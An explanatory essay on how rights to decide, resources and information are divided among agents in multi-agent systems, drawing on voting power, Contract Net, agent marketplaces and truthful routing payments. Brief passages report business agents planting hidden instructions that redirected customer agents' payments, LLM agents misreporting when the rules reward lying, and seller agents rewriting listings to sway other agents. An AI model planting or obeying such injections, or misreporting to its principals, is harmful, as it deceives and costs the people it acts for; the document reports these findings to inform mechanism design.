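# Distributing control and power among the agents of a multi-agent system

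## What is divided when control is distributed

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions together determine an outcome. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, such as a program, a robot or a person. In most recent systems the agents are language models, which are programs that generate text, with tools that let them search the web, run code or send a payment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop in which such an agent works. The model reads the history of what it has done and seen, picks an action, and adds the result to the history before the next turn.

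A designer can let one agent decide everything while the others carry out its orders, or can distribute control so that no agent dominates. Distributing control means dividing up rights to decide, resources and information. Suppose a company gives its office purchasing to three agents. The stock agent knows what is in the cupboards, the supplier agent collects quotes, and the budget agent knows how much money is left. Someone has to decide who may approve an order (a right to decide), who holds the company card and how much computing time each agent gets (resources), and who can see the stock list, the quotes and the accounts (information). An agent can have one of these without another. For example, it may have the right to refuse any order above €1,000 but know only what the requesting agent chose to write down about the order.

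### Four ways to arrange a purchasing team

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who can send messages to whom and by who, if anyone, has the last word.

In an *independent* arrangement the agents never talk to each other. Each one gets the whole job, say restocking printer paper, and works out an order alone, and a simple program then collects the results. In the version that Kim and colleagues built, the program strings the answers together and compares nothing. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses a different rule: take the first attempt that succeeded or, failing that, the first that finished. Either way no agent checks another's work. (And if every agent can place its order without waiting for the collecting program, the company gets its paper three times.)

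A *centralised* arrangement adds a supervisor agent, which splits the task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Here the supervisor asks the stock agent how much paper remains, the supplier agent for quotes and the budget agent what the company can afford, then places the order. The subagents see only their own work and the supervisor's messages. The designer still has to decide whether the supervisor can override a subagent, for example by placing an order that the budget agent has rejected.

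If the three agents have no supervisor and write to each other directly, the arrangement is *decentralised*. They exchange proposals and objections over several rounds until they agree. No agent has authority over the others, but someone must decide in advance what counts as agreement and what happens if the agents don't reach it.

The word *hybrid* has two different meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for a supervisor plus some direct messages between subagents, so that the stock agent can ask the supplier agent about delivery dates without going through the supervisor. This distributes information, but the supervisor still makes the final decisions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) uses it for systems in which the top level sets the plan and the lower agents have some freedom in carrying it out, which distributes decision rights as well. A company buying a "hybrid" system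 would benefit from asking which kind it is.

### Why spread control, and what it costs

The most familiar reason to distribute control is that a centralised team has a single point of failure. The supervisor can stop all purchasing by crashing, or order 5,000 chairs by misreading a decimal point. Peers can carry on after losing an agent only if another agent can do its work. A team with one stock agent loses the stock list when that agent fails, however control is arranged. Distributing control also gives little protection against correlated failures, in which several agents make the same mistake. For example, agents that run on the same model may misread an invoice in the same way.

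Another reason to distribute control is local knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. A central board receives such facts late, or as statistics that average away the details that mattered. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, but recognised that this person knows little about anywhere else. His answer was prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it without needing to learn why. A purchasing team has no such internal prices unless someone builds them in, so its agents must send each other messages instead. Compressing what each agent knows into messages loses information that a single agent would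 keep in one memory. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

Dividing control also protects against abuse. Companies have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, connect this rule, which computer-security researchers call separation of duty, with James Madison's warning of 1788 against the "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department". With language models, error is as much a concern as theft. In the design of *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), agents propose actions and a separate policy layer approves or rejects them, so no component can act on a mistake alone. The agents cannot rewrite the rules because a new rule needs the signatures of two people.

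All of this requires messages, which add calls to the language model. If each of $n$ agents takes up to $k$ reasoning steps in a round, a team makes about $r \times n \times k$ calls over $r$ rounds, compared with $k$ for a single agent. Three agents taking ten steps each over two rounds make about sixty calls instead of ten. The team also takes longer, because the rounds must run one after another and agents must wait for messages before answering them. Kim and colleagues measured overheads from 58 per cent for independent teams to 515 per cent for hybrid ones, relative to a single agent.

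Unclear responsibility is the drawback that is hardest to quantify. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task means handing over authority and responsibility as well as work. They worry about long chains of delegation. Suppose the supervisor asks the supplier agent for cheap cleaning fluid, the supplier agent passes the request to an outside search agent, and the company ends up with a drum of something it may not legally store, even though every agent followed an instruction that looked harmless. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. The wider this zone is, the further a small misunderstanding spreads. They propose agents that sometimes stop to query a permitted but ambiguous request, which adds messages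 and delay.

Holding someone to account afterwards is also harder with programs than with people. A human buyer takes care because she knows she may lose her job over a reckless order. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a program places the order, the response happens around the program, and accountability moves away from the process that chose the action. This problem also arises with a single agent, so it is not strictly a result of distribution. But a chain of five agents has five such processes to examine, possibly with a different person behind each.

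### Authority and control

So far, "the supervisor decides" has meant that the supervisor has the right to decide, which doesn't guarantee that it determines what the company buys. Authority is the recognised right to decide something, and control is the ability to determine what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes the same distinction between "formal" and "real" authority and models how the two diverge.

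A principal is the person or agent on whose behalf another agent acts. In the model, the principal has the right to choose a project, and both she and her agent investigate the options. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, but effort lowers their utility. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, she approves the agent's recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The agent's choice therefore goes through with probability $(1-E)e$, even though only the principal has the right to decide.

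Put in some invented numbers. A purchasing manager has time to look properly into one order in five ($E = 0.2$), and her buying agent does its homework nine times in ten ($e = 0.9$). The manager then determines 20 per cent of the orders and the agent 72 per cent, and in the remaining 8 per cent neither knows enough and the company buys nothing. How much this hurts depends on how far their interests agree. If her own favourite is worth $B$ to her and the agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ on average, she can expect

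$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

before the cost of her effort. That comes to about $0.85B$ when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $0.56B$ when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The supervisor could check more orders, but checking takes effort, and in the model it also weakens the agent's incentive to investigate. The agent's reward for finding things out is proportional to $1-E$, the chance that nobody overrules it, so closer supervision reduces that reward. Nobody knows whether a language model would also investigate less under closer supervision. The model's point about overload does apply to language models. A supervisor with forty subagents and no time to read their reports has very little control over them, even though it has the right to decide in every case.

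Information drives the result, and an agent that supplies it can do more harm than just recommending its own favourite. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* acknowledges this weakness in its own policy layer. If an agent falsifies the facts it sends up for judgment, even incorruptible rules will always produce a false verdict. The policy layer must therefore get the decisive facts from another component or collect them itself.

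Chen and colleagues made the distinction measurable, using "realised authority" for what is called control here. They list outcomes that matter, such as money reaching a client's account. For each outcome, they look for every group of participants that can bring it about but would fail if any member dropped out. A bank's case handler who can pay the client directly is a group of one, but if a payment reviewer has to approve the payment, the group has two members. The size of the smallest such group, averaged over all the outcomes a system can produce, measures how much joint action the system requires.

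They applied this to 599 outcomes in three coding assistants. In the modes of OpenAI's Codex that require approval, the system could produce 597 of the outcomes. The assistant could produce 318 of these alone, and the other 279 also required a reviewer, either the human user or another model. The average number of parties needed per outcome was $(318 + 2 \times 279)/597$, or about 1.47. Full Access mode added only two outcomes. Its main effect was to remove the need for anyone's consent, which lowered the average to exactly 1.

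Chen and colleagues also found that adding agents does not always divide control. If a company adds a second buying agent with its own company card, the original agent can spend as freely as before, and two agents can now spend the company's money. They call this replication, and they found it in the helper agents that Codex can start, which had the same measured authority as the assistant that started them. Adding an agent divides control only when the new agent's participation is necessary.

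### Fifty votes, forty-nine votes and one

Everyone can see the shares in a vote, but those shares can misrepresent how much power each agent has. Suppose the purchasing agents of three departments, Sales, Research and Legal, pool €100,000 and vote on joint orders, with one vote for every €1,000 contributed. Sales has 50 votes, Research 49 and Legal 1, and an order needs a quota of 51. Research has almost as many votes as Sales, yet it has no more power than Legal, because either one can pass an order with Sales and neither can pass one without it.

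To see who has power, list the groups that can pass an order and ask whose withdrawal would sink it.

| Agents voting yes | Votes | Decisive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Research | 99 | Sales, Research |
| Sales, Legal | 51 | Sales, Legal |
| Sales, Research, Legal | 100 | Sales |

Research and Legal together have 50 votes, one too few. The Banzhaf index of a voter is the number of winning groups in which that voter is decisive, divided by the total of such counts for all voters. In the notation of Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*,

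$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

Sales is decisive three times, Research once and Legal once, which gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the power. Research contributed forty-nine times as much money as Legal but has the same power. Voters with unequal votes can also all have equal power. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) gives an example in which three voters have 8, 7 and 2 votes and the quota is 9. Any two of them can win, so all three are equally powerful.

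The index is named after an American lawyer, Banzhaf, whose *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) measured a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of votes in which that voter could change the result. His followers later introduced percentages that add up to 100, but Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) warns against reading these as shares of a fixed amount of power. In the purchasing vote, for example, raising the quota to 100, so that every order needs all three agents, increases Research's share from 20 to 33 per cent. Yet Research can still change the result in only a quarter of the combinations. Its share rises because the fraction for Sales falls from three quarters to one quarter.

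Banzhaf also made clear that his method measures the voting rules, not the voters' behaviour. It counts all combinations of votes as equally likely, although real voters have habits. If the Sales and Research agents run on the same model and nearly always vote alike, Legal will hardly ever be decisive, despite its 20 per cent.

On an open network, one party can pose as many agents to gain votes or shares, which is called a Sybil attack. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents, two votes each and a quota of 6, so each agent has a third of the power. One of them splits into two agents with one vote each. All four agents are now needed to reach the quota, so each has a quarter of the power and the cheat holds half. With a quota of 5, the same split reduces the cheat's total from a third to a quarter. Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two can at most double an agent's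 power index, and that working out whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it. In the quota-6 case, the cheat could already block every decision before the split and can do no more afterwards, so it gains only money, and only if payouts follow the index.

A weighted vote is a simple example of a mechanism, a set of rules that turns agents' reports into a decision and, often, payments. The questions to ask about any mechanism, be it a vote, an auction or a chain of approvals, are who decides, who can check or replace the decider, and what happens when an agent fails or cheats.

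## Contract Net: assigning tasks by announcement and bid

Without a supervisor to assign work, an agent with a task has to find another agent that is able and free to do it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called this the "connection problem" and solved it with a bidding procedure. The agent with the task announces it, other agents can bid for it, and the announcer picks a winner. Smith designed the protocol for networks of computers and tried it in a simulator called CNET.

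### One contract from start to finish

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its agents have sensors but little processing power, while others can process data but have no sensors. Agent 25, a processor, needs signals to work on, so it broadcasts an announcement with four parts. The *task abstraction* gives the type of task and agent 25's position. The *eligibility specification* limits bidding to agents in area A that have a sensor. The *bid specification* lists what a bid must contain, here the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The *expiration time* is the deadline for bids.

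A sensor agent may receive several such announcements. It prefers the nearest processor because distance makes communication harder, so it waits until just before the deadline of the nearest one it has heard from and then bids. Agent 42 bids with three sensors, S1, S2 and T1. Agent 25 wants a set of sensors that covers its whole area with a good mix of types, and it awards agent 42 a contract for S1 and S2 only.

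Agent 25 is now the *manager* of this contract and agent 42 the *contractor*. The contractor does the work and sends a final report with the result, plus interim reports if the manager requests them. If the contractor breaks down, the manager can detect this and announce the task again. The manager can also end the contract early.

An agent can be a manager in one contract and a contractor in another at the same time. For example, a contractor may split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those subcontracts. Each role lasts for only one task, so no agent is permanently in charge. Any agent can announce work, so no single crash can stop the whole network from assigning tasks. When the network is so busy that announcements get no bids, idle agents can instead advertise themselves to managers.

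Each contract is still a small hierarchy, and subcontracting stacks these hierarchies on top of each other. If agent 25 terminates agent 42's contract, all of agent 42's subcontracts end too.

### What the manager keeps

Smith describes the award as "mutual selection", because contractors choose which tasks to bid on and managers choose among the bids. But the manager has far more control. It writes the eligibility rules, is the only agent that sees all the bids, decides which bid is good enough and receives the results. To save messages, Smith chose not to send rejections to losing bidders, so they can hardly contest the award.

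Suppose a manager needs a document translated and accepts bids until 12:05. Agent A offers at 12:01 to do it in 50 minutes, agent B offers 30 minutes at 12:02, and agent C offers 20 minutes at 12:04. Under Smith's protocol, the manager ranks each bid as it arrives and awards the contract immediately if the bid is satisfactory. If "satisfactory" means under an hour, A wins at 12:01 and the translation arrives at 12:51. If it means under 25 minutes, C wins and the translation arrives at 12:24. The manager sets this threshold, so it can determine who wins before anyone bids. Smith allowed immediate awards because waiting for every deadline would slow the network, but awarding immediately also gives an advantage to whoever answers first.

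The protocol assumes that bidders are honest and willing. It does not check that agent 42 really has three sensors. Bids are binding, so an agent that wins two contracts queues them and does both. These assumptions are reasonable when one designer has programmed all the agents to solve one problem, but much less so when the agents have different owners. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents misreported thoroughly when the rules rewarded it, and that rules under which lying never benefits the liar worked even better on them than on people. This is encouraging for designers who can find such rules, for example by choosing payments that make honest bids worthwhile.

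### Honest bids that are wrong

A bidder can also be honest but mistaken. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to forecast their chances of solving each of 93 real software problems. The models all solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the problems, but their forecasts varied much more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted an average success rate of 93 per cent and GPT-5.2 predicted 63 per cent, although both solved 80.6 per cent.

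Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest price at which each model should take a job, given its own forecast. If an attempt costs $c$, failure costs a penalty of $2 and the model puts its chance of success at $p$, it breaks even at

$$b = \frac{c + 2(1-p)}{p}.$$

For an attempt that costs ten cents, a forecast of 93 per cent gives a bid of 26 cents and a forecast of 63 per cent gives a bid of $1.33. An accurate forecast of 81 per cent would give 59 cents. Fradkin and Krishnan tested each model's bids separately against a random price ceiling between zero and one dollar. Gemini won 84.6 per cent of its auctions and made the largest profit of the six models, while GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent.

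In a further experiment, the six models bid against each other for 50 tasks. The market solved 23 of them, while a central router (a single model that assigned the work directly) solved 27. The difference could easily be luck, since the same market had solved 29 in an earlier run. Fradkin and Krishnan mostly blame the bad run on Gemini, whose aggressive bids crowded out models better suited to the tasks. An agent can win more than its share of the work in this way without lying. When the researchers told each bidder its own track record, the market solved 28. Newer models have since replaced all six, and may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

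### From bids to prices

A Contract Net manager can compare the bids for its own task, but it can't tell whether another manager needs the winning bidder more. Prices can carry that information, as Hayek argued using the example of tin. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) applied his argument to software. In its "agoric" systems (from the Greek *agora*, marketplace), programs charge each other for services and pay for memory and processor time. A program might store a result as long as storage costs less than recalculating it each time it is needed. If the price of memory rose, programs would then delete their least useful results.

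Miller and Drexler expected some central control to remain alongside trade. Advertising, negotiating and keeping accounts all use resources, and for small transactions this overhead outweighs the benefit of trade. Small programs would therefore form "firms" with simple internal rules, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) was a working market of this kind that sold time on idle office computers. Programs submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Since the winner's own bid didn't set the price, a program had good reason to bid what the time was worth to it. An earlier system, Enterprise, assigned tasks much as Contract Net did, but it had no prices, so its users couldn't choose between a fast, expensive machine and a slow, cheap one.

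In Spawn, money determined each program's share of the machines. When Waldspurger and colleagues simulated 64 machines and funded three programs in the ratio 3:2:1, the programs received machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. A program could start as many subprograms as it liked, but it had to divide its existing money among them. This protects against one kind of Sybil attack, in which a program splits itself into ten to get more turns from a scheduler that gives every program an equal turn.

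Power therefore moved to whoever handed out the money. Users could earn some by selling time on their own machines, but human administrators negotiated the main allocations. Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to protect Spawn against forged currency or cheating agents.

### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led team (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which language models buy and sell, with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. One set of runs used invented data about Mexican restaurants, and another used invented data about contractors. A customer agent searches for businesses and asks them questions, the business agents reply with priced proposals, and the customer agent pays for the one it wants. The customer agent thus acts as Smith's manager, and the proposals are the bids.

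Bansal and colleagues measured how well customers did. A customer's utility from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $V$ is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set $V$ at twice the average price of the requested items. Take a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, for a customer who also wants to sit outdoors. $V$ is then $22. Buying the plate for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gives a utility of $12, and buying it for $9 at one without gives −$9. Welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. It leaves out how the businesses fared.

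With perfect search, in which the marketplace gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Results were worse when the agents had to write their own search queries and work through lists of ten. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see.

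Customer agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the figure compares how often first and later proposals won, not how much quality customers gave up for speed. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 fell below that range, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The agents were told to find the lowest price that met all the requirements, yet many stopped looking after one offer. Smith's managers could also accept the first satisfactory bid, but under a rule that the designer had chosen and could change.

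The models in the experiment, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models, are now out of date, but order bias remains a problem in newer work. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards early options in AI shoppers, and *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for order effects before measuring its preferences. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between tools with identical descriptions, and the first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, except with Claude, which favoured the second. These newer tests mostly concern position in a list, where Bansal and colleagues had found little bias in the leading models. They don't show that a fast reply still brings the same advantage.

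Training may teach agents to try several potential partners before committing to one. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent with three potential buyers. Before training, it negotiated only with the buyer whose opening bid was highest, at $10.50, and never discovered that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After training, it tried all three before committing and captured 84.7 per cent of the available gain, up from 1.5 per cent. This is only one example, and it concerns a seller.

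Even agents that compare every offer may not produce an efficient market. Miller and Drexler were encouraged by experiments in which simple programs traded about as efficiently as people in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers. But when Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), prices settled more slowly than in human markets or not at all, and the trades were less efficient.

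### Who gains power in an open market

If customers' agents take the first acceptable offer, the business with the fastest servers gains power over what people buy, even if its food is worse. Sellers can also gain from what they write about themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' study, some business agents added fake awards or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but with weaker models such instructions often redirected every payment to the business that wrote them. *Toolflation* (2026) found that seller agents rewrite their listings to appeal to other agents without being told to, which distorts markets. Sellers may not need any of these tricks if they keep prices high together.

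The marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. It could also check sellers' claims and publish their track records. Each remedy would give more power to the company that runs the marketplace, which already handles all searches, messages and payments in Bansal and colleagues' design. Search quality largely determined whether welfare was near-optimal or much worse, so whoever controls the search results has much control over who trades with whom.

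*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies two further ways for a platform to steer a market in which agents bid to answer users' questions. The platform can enter its own model in the bidding, which limits what the other agents can charge, or it can remove weak performers before the bidding starts. Both may well serve users, but a platform that does both decides which agents compete with its own model.

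## Internet routing: paying self-interested agents to report truthfully

A Contract Net manager assumes that bids are truthful, which is risky when the bidders have different owners. The Internet has this problem because it consists of thousands of independently owned networks, and data often has to cross several of them to reach its destination. Carrying other people's traffic uses up capacity, and only the network carrying it knows what that costs. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2002), in *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, looked for a way to send every packet (a small unit of data) along the cheapest route even though the networks may lie about their costs.

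They treated this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested agents will produce a desired outcome. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the other agents report, so agents don't need to guess what the others will do.

The model is much simpler than the real Internet. In it, each network has a single cost per packet, and all traffic takes the cheapest route. Real networks choose routes by commercial policy, and most carry traffic only for their own customers.

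### Why lying does not pay

Suppose X wants to send a packet to Z. One route runs through network A, at a cost of 2, and then network C, at a cost of 1. The only alternative runs through network B, at a cost of 5. (This is Feigenbaum and colleagues' example with the letters changed.) If X paid each network the cost it reported, A would do well to report 3.9, since the route through A and C stays cheaper than B until A reports 4. But A doesn't know B's cost. If A guesses too high and reports more than 4, the packet goes through B, which costs 2 more than the route through A and C.

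The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, named after three economists, removes the reason to guess. Each network on the chosen route receives its own reported cost plus the extra cost that the route would have without it:

$$p_k = c_k + (d_{-k} - d).$$

Here $c_k$ is network $k$'s reported cost, $d$ is the cost of the cheapest route, and $d_{-k}$ is the cost of the cheapest route that avoids $k$. A receives $2 + (5 - 3) = 4$ and C receives $1 + (5 - 3) = 3$. B receives no payment because it carries no traffic.

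A's report enters the formula twice, once as $c_k$ and once with a minus sign as part of $d$, so it cancels out. A receives 4 for any report below 4, and nothing for any report above it. Its report therefore affects only whether it gets the traffic. With a true cost of 2, A makes a profit of 2 by reporting truthfully. Reporting 3 would not increase that profit, and reporting 4.5 would lose it. If A's true cost were 4.5, it could win the traffic by reporting 2, but it would then lose 0.5 on every packet. The Spawn market used the same idea when it charged the highest bidder the second-highest bid.

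Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that these are the only strategy-proof payments if traffic always takes the cheapest route and networks that carry nothing receive nothing. They started from an older theorem that a strategy-proof payment must equal the agent's own cost, minus the total cost to everyone, plus an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. If $k$'s cost is infinite, it carries nothing and must receive nothing, so that amount must equal the total cost of routing everything without $k$. A designer who wants different payments, but still wants to pay nothing to networks that carry nothing, must therefore give up either truthful reports or cheapest routes.

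### Overpayment, collusion and monopoly

A major drawback is that payments can greatly exceed costs. X pays 7 for a route that costs 3, even though B's route costs only 5. In another of Feigenbaum and colleagues' examples, C receives 9 for a packet that costs it 1 to carry, because the sender's only detour costs 9. In theory, such overpayments have no upper limit. To gauge their size in practice, Feigenbaum and colleagues took a map of the Internet and gave every network a cost of 1. The average payment was 1.44 and the highest was 9. Most networks had an equally cheap competing route, so 64 per cent of the payments were exactly 1. Unequal costs would change these figures.

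The overpayment also rewards a kind of Sybil attack. If one company ran A and C as a single network with a cost of 3, it would receive 5. It would receive 7 by running them as two networks, and 9 by running three networks with a cost of 1 each. Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from misreporting a cost, so an owner can still gain by misreporting how many networks it has.

It also does not prevent agents from gaining by lying together. A receives 5 minus C's report, and C receives 5 minus A's report, so each gains when the other understates its cost and loses when the other overstates it. If both report zero, each receives 5, and X pays 10. B can also help them by reporting 9 instead of 5, which raises A's payment to 8 and C's to 7. B carries no traffic either way, so it loses nothing by lying, and a small bribe would be enough to persuade it.

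If no route from X to Z avoids C, $d_{-k}$ doesn't exist and the formula doesn't define a payment. C can then charge whatever X is able to pay. Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed that there is always a way around any single network, and kept only 5,773 of the 9,107 networks on their map to satisfy this condition. They conjectured that high payments would attract new links, which would lower prices. That may well happen where links are cheap to build, but until then the payment rule doesn't limit what a monopoly can charge.

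### When nobody covers the shortfall

In the routing example, X pays whatever price the formula sets. But a buyer usually has a private limit on what it will pay and may refuse to buy above it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for an item. They proved that if the possible values overlap, no trading scheme can meet all four of these conditions: both sides do best by being honest, both take part willingly, no outsider adds money, and the item is traded whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

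Suppose the seller values the item at €30 and the buyer at €45. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the buyer pays €30 and the seller receives €45, so someone else has to supply the missing €15, which equals the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that other payment rules can't reduce this subsidy much. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100, the required subsidy averages at least €16.67 per pair of traders, which equals their average gain from trade.

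Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme produces a trade only when the buyer values the item at least €25 more than the seller does. In one such scheme, which resembles ordinary haggling, both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller who values the item at €30 asks for €45 and the buyer who values it at €45 offers about €38, so they don't trade. This scheme misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the trades it misses are the least valuable. The loss shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers.

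Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who can subsidise or exploit the two sides. In the same example, a broker who maximises their own profit allows a trade only if the values differ by at least €50.

### Language models as bidders

Strategy-proofness helps only if the agents recognise that honesty is their best strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four language models bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The items were worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. All four models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. In their written plans, they often aimed to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only makes the bidder more likely to lose.

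The average underbid fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 in an equivalent auction where the price rises and bidders only decide whether to stay in or leave. Instructions explaining that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, also helped, but telling the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse. These are old models, and Zhu and colleagues found that more capable ones already bid close to their true values.

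*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The theory assumes that each agent has fixed preferences, but a language model's preferences depend on its prompt. The paper proves that for any payment scheme, there is some combination of prompts under which honesty is not the best strategy for at least one agent. It does not show that such prompts are common. The objection also seems weaker when a model bids for a company, because the company's costs stay the same whatever the prompt, though the company has to make sure that the model pursues the company's interests.

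*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a strategy-proof mechanism for dividing a job among companies that sell access to language models. The job consists of connected tasks, such as planning a program, editing it and checking the result. Each provider has a private cost per unit of work. Switching providers between tasks adds work, because the new provider has to process all the accumulated text from scratch. STAR therefore chooses the providers for all the tasks together.

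To reduce overpayment, STAR makes it harder for providers that are likely to have low costs to win. Suppose one provider's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, while its rival's range is 2 to 3 and the rival reports 2.2. A plain strategy-proof rule gives the first provider the work whenever it reports less than 2.2, and pays it 2.2. STAR instead gives the work to the provider with the lowest score. When costs are evenly spread, the score is twice the report, minus the bottom of the provider's range. The rival scores 2.4, so the first provider has to report less than 1.7 to win, and then receives 1.7. The drawback is that the work can go to the more expensive provider, as it does here if the first provider's cost is 2.

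Liu and colleagues tested STAR on synthetic jobs. When the providers' cost distributions differed strongly, it paid 22 to 31 per cent less than the plain rule. In one setting, it paid 1.84 for work that cost the providers 1.45, while the plain rule paid 2.53 for work that cost 1.26. When every provider's costs were evenly spread over its range, the saving was only 1 to 3 per cent. They also tried 901 bids in one test case, and none earned more than the truthful bid.

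These guarantees require the mechanism to find the best assignment exactly, which can take too long in a large market. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) used Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments in a simulated market where the mechanism did not always choose the best assignment. With 90 agents, a lie was profitable in all ten runs.

### Who runs the mechanism

STAR depends on a central program, the orchestrator, to decide which providers are eligible, specify how to measure their work, collect all reported costs and calculate all payments. A strategy-proof mechanism gives providers no reason to lie about their costs, but it doesn't prevent lying by whoever runs the mechanism, who therefore holds a great deal of power. In the routing example, a central office could tell A and C that B had reported 3.5, and so pay them only 2.5 and 1.5. If it still charged X the full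 7, it could keep 3, and neither A nor C could detect the lie without seeing B's report.

Feigenbaum and colleagues saw no obvious candidate whom competing networks would all trust to calculate the payments, so they had the networks do it themselves. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network already keeps a table of the best route it knows to every destination, and sends the table to its neighbours whenever it changes. The neighbours use it to improve their own tables and pass on any changes. Feigenbaum and colleagues added the reported costs and the payments to these tables, which makes the messages longer but requires no new kind of message.

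In the example, X starts by setting the payments for A and C to infinity. Its neighbour B then sends a table showing a direct link to Z. X works out that a detour through B would avoid both A and C and cost 5. The cheapest route costs 3, so X owes A 4 and C 3. If a neighbour's own best route runs through A, X instead adjusts the payment that the neighbour has calculated for A by the difference between their routes. Each payment can only fall as X hears of cheaper detours. Feigenbaum and colleagues (2005), in the journal version of the paper, proved that the number of rounds of messages is at most the number of steps in the longest of the cheapest routes and detours. On their map that meant 11 rounds, compared with 8 for finding the routes alone. If a route changes, the calculation starts again.

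But X now calculates its own bill, so it has an obvious reason to write down 2 for A instead of 4. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged this problem. *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) describes a real case of such cheating. Some volunteers who lent their computers to SETI@home's search for extraterrestrial life altered the software to submit junk as finished work, just to climb a leader board, which is a weaker incentive than the money at stake for networks.

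Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, had each network's neighbours check its work. A network X must forward every message it receives to all its neighbours, which repeat X's calculations and keep their own copies of its tables. If X alters a message from neighbour B before passing it to neighbour A, B still knows what it originally sent. Each payment entry also records which neighbour's message last changed it, which exposes messages X makes up.

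A trusted "bank", not the neighbours, judges whether X has cheated. It collects a short digital fingerprint of X's tables from X and from each neighbour. If the fingerprints differ, everyone has to repeat that phase of the calculation, and no traffic flows until the fingerprints match. Once traffic is flowing, the bank also checks the payments, and fines a cheat slightly more than it stood to gain. Reports to the bank may pass through other networks, so the senders sign them cryptographically to reveal any tampering.

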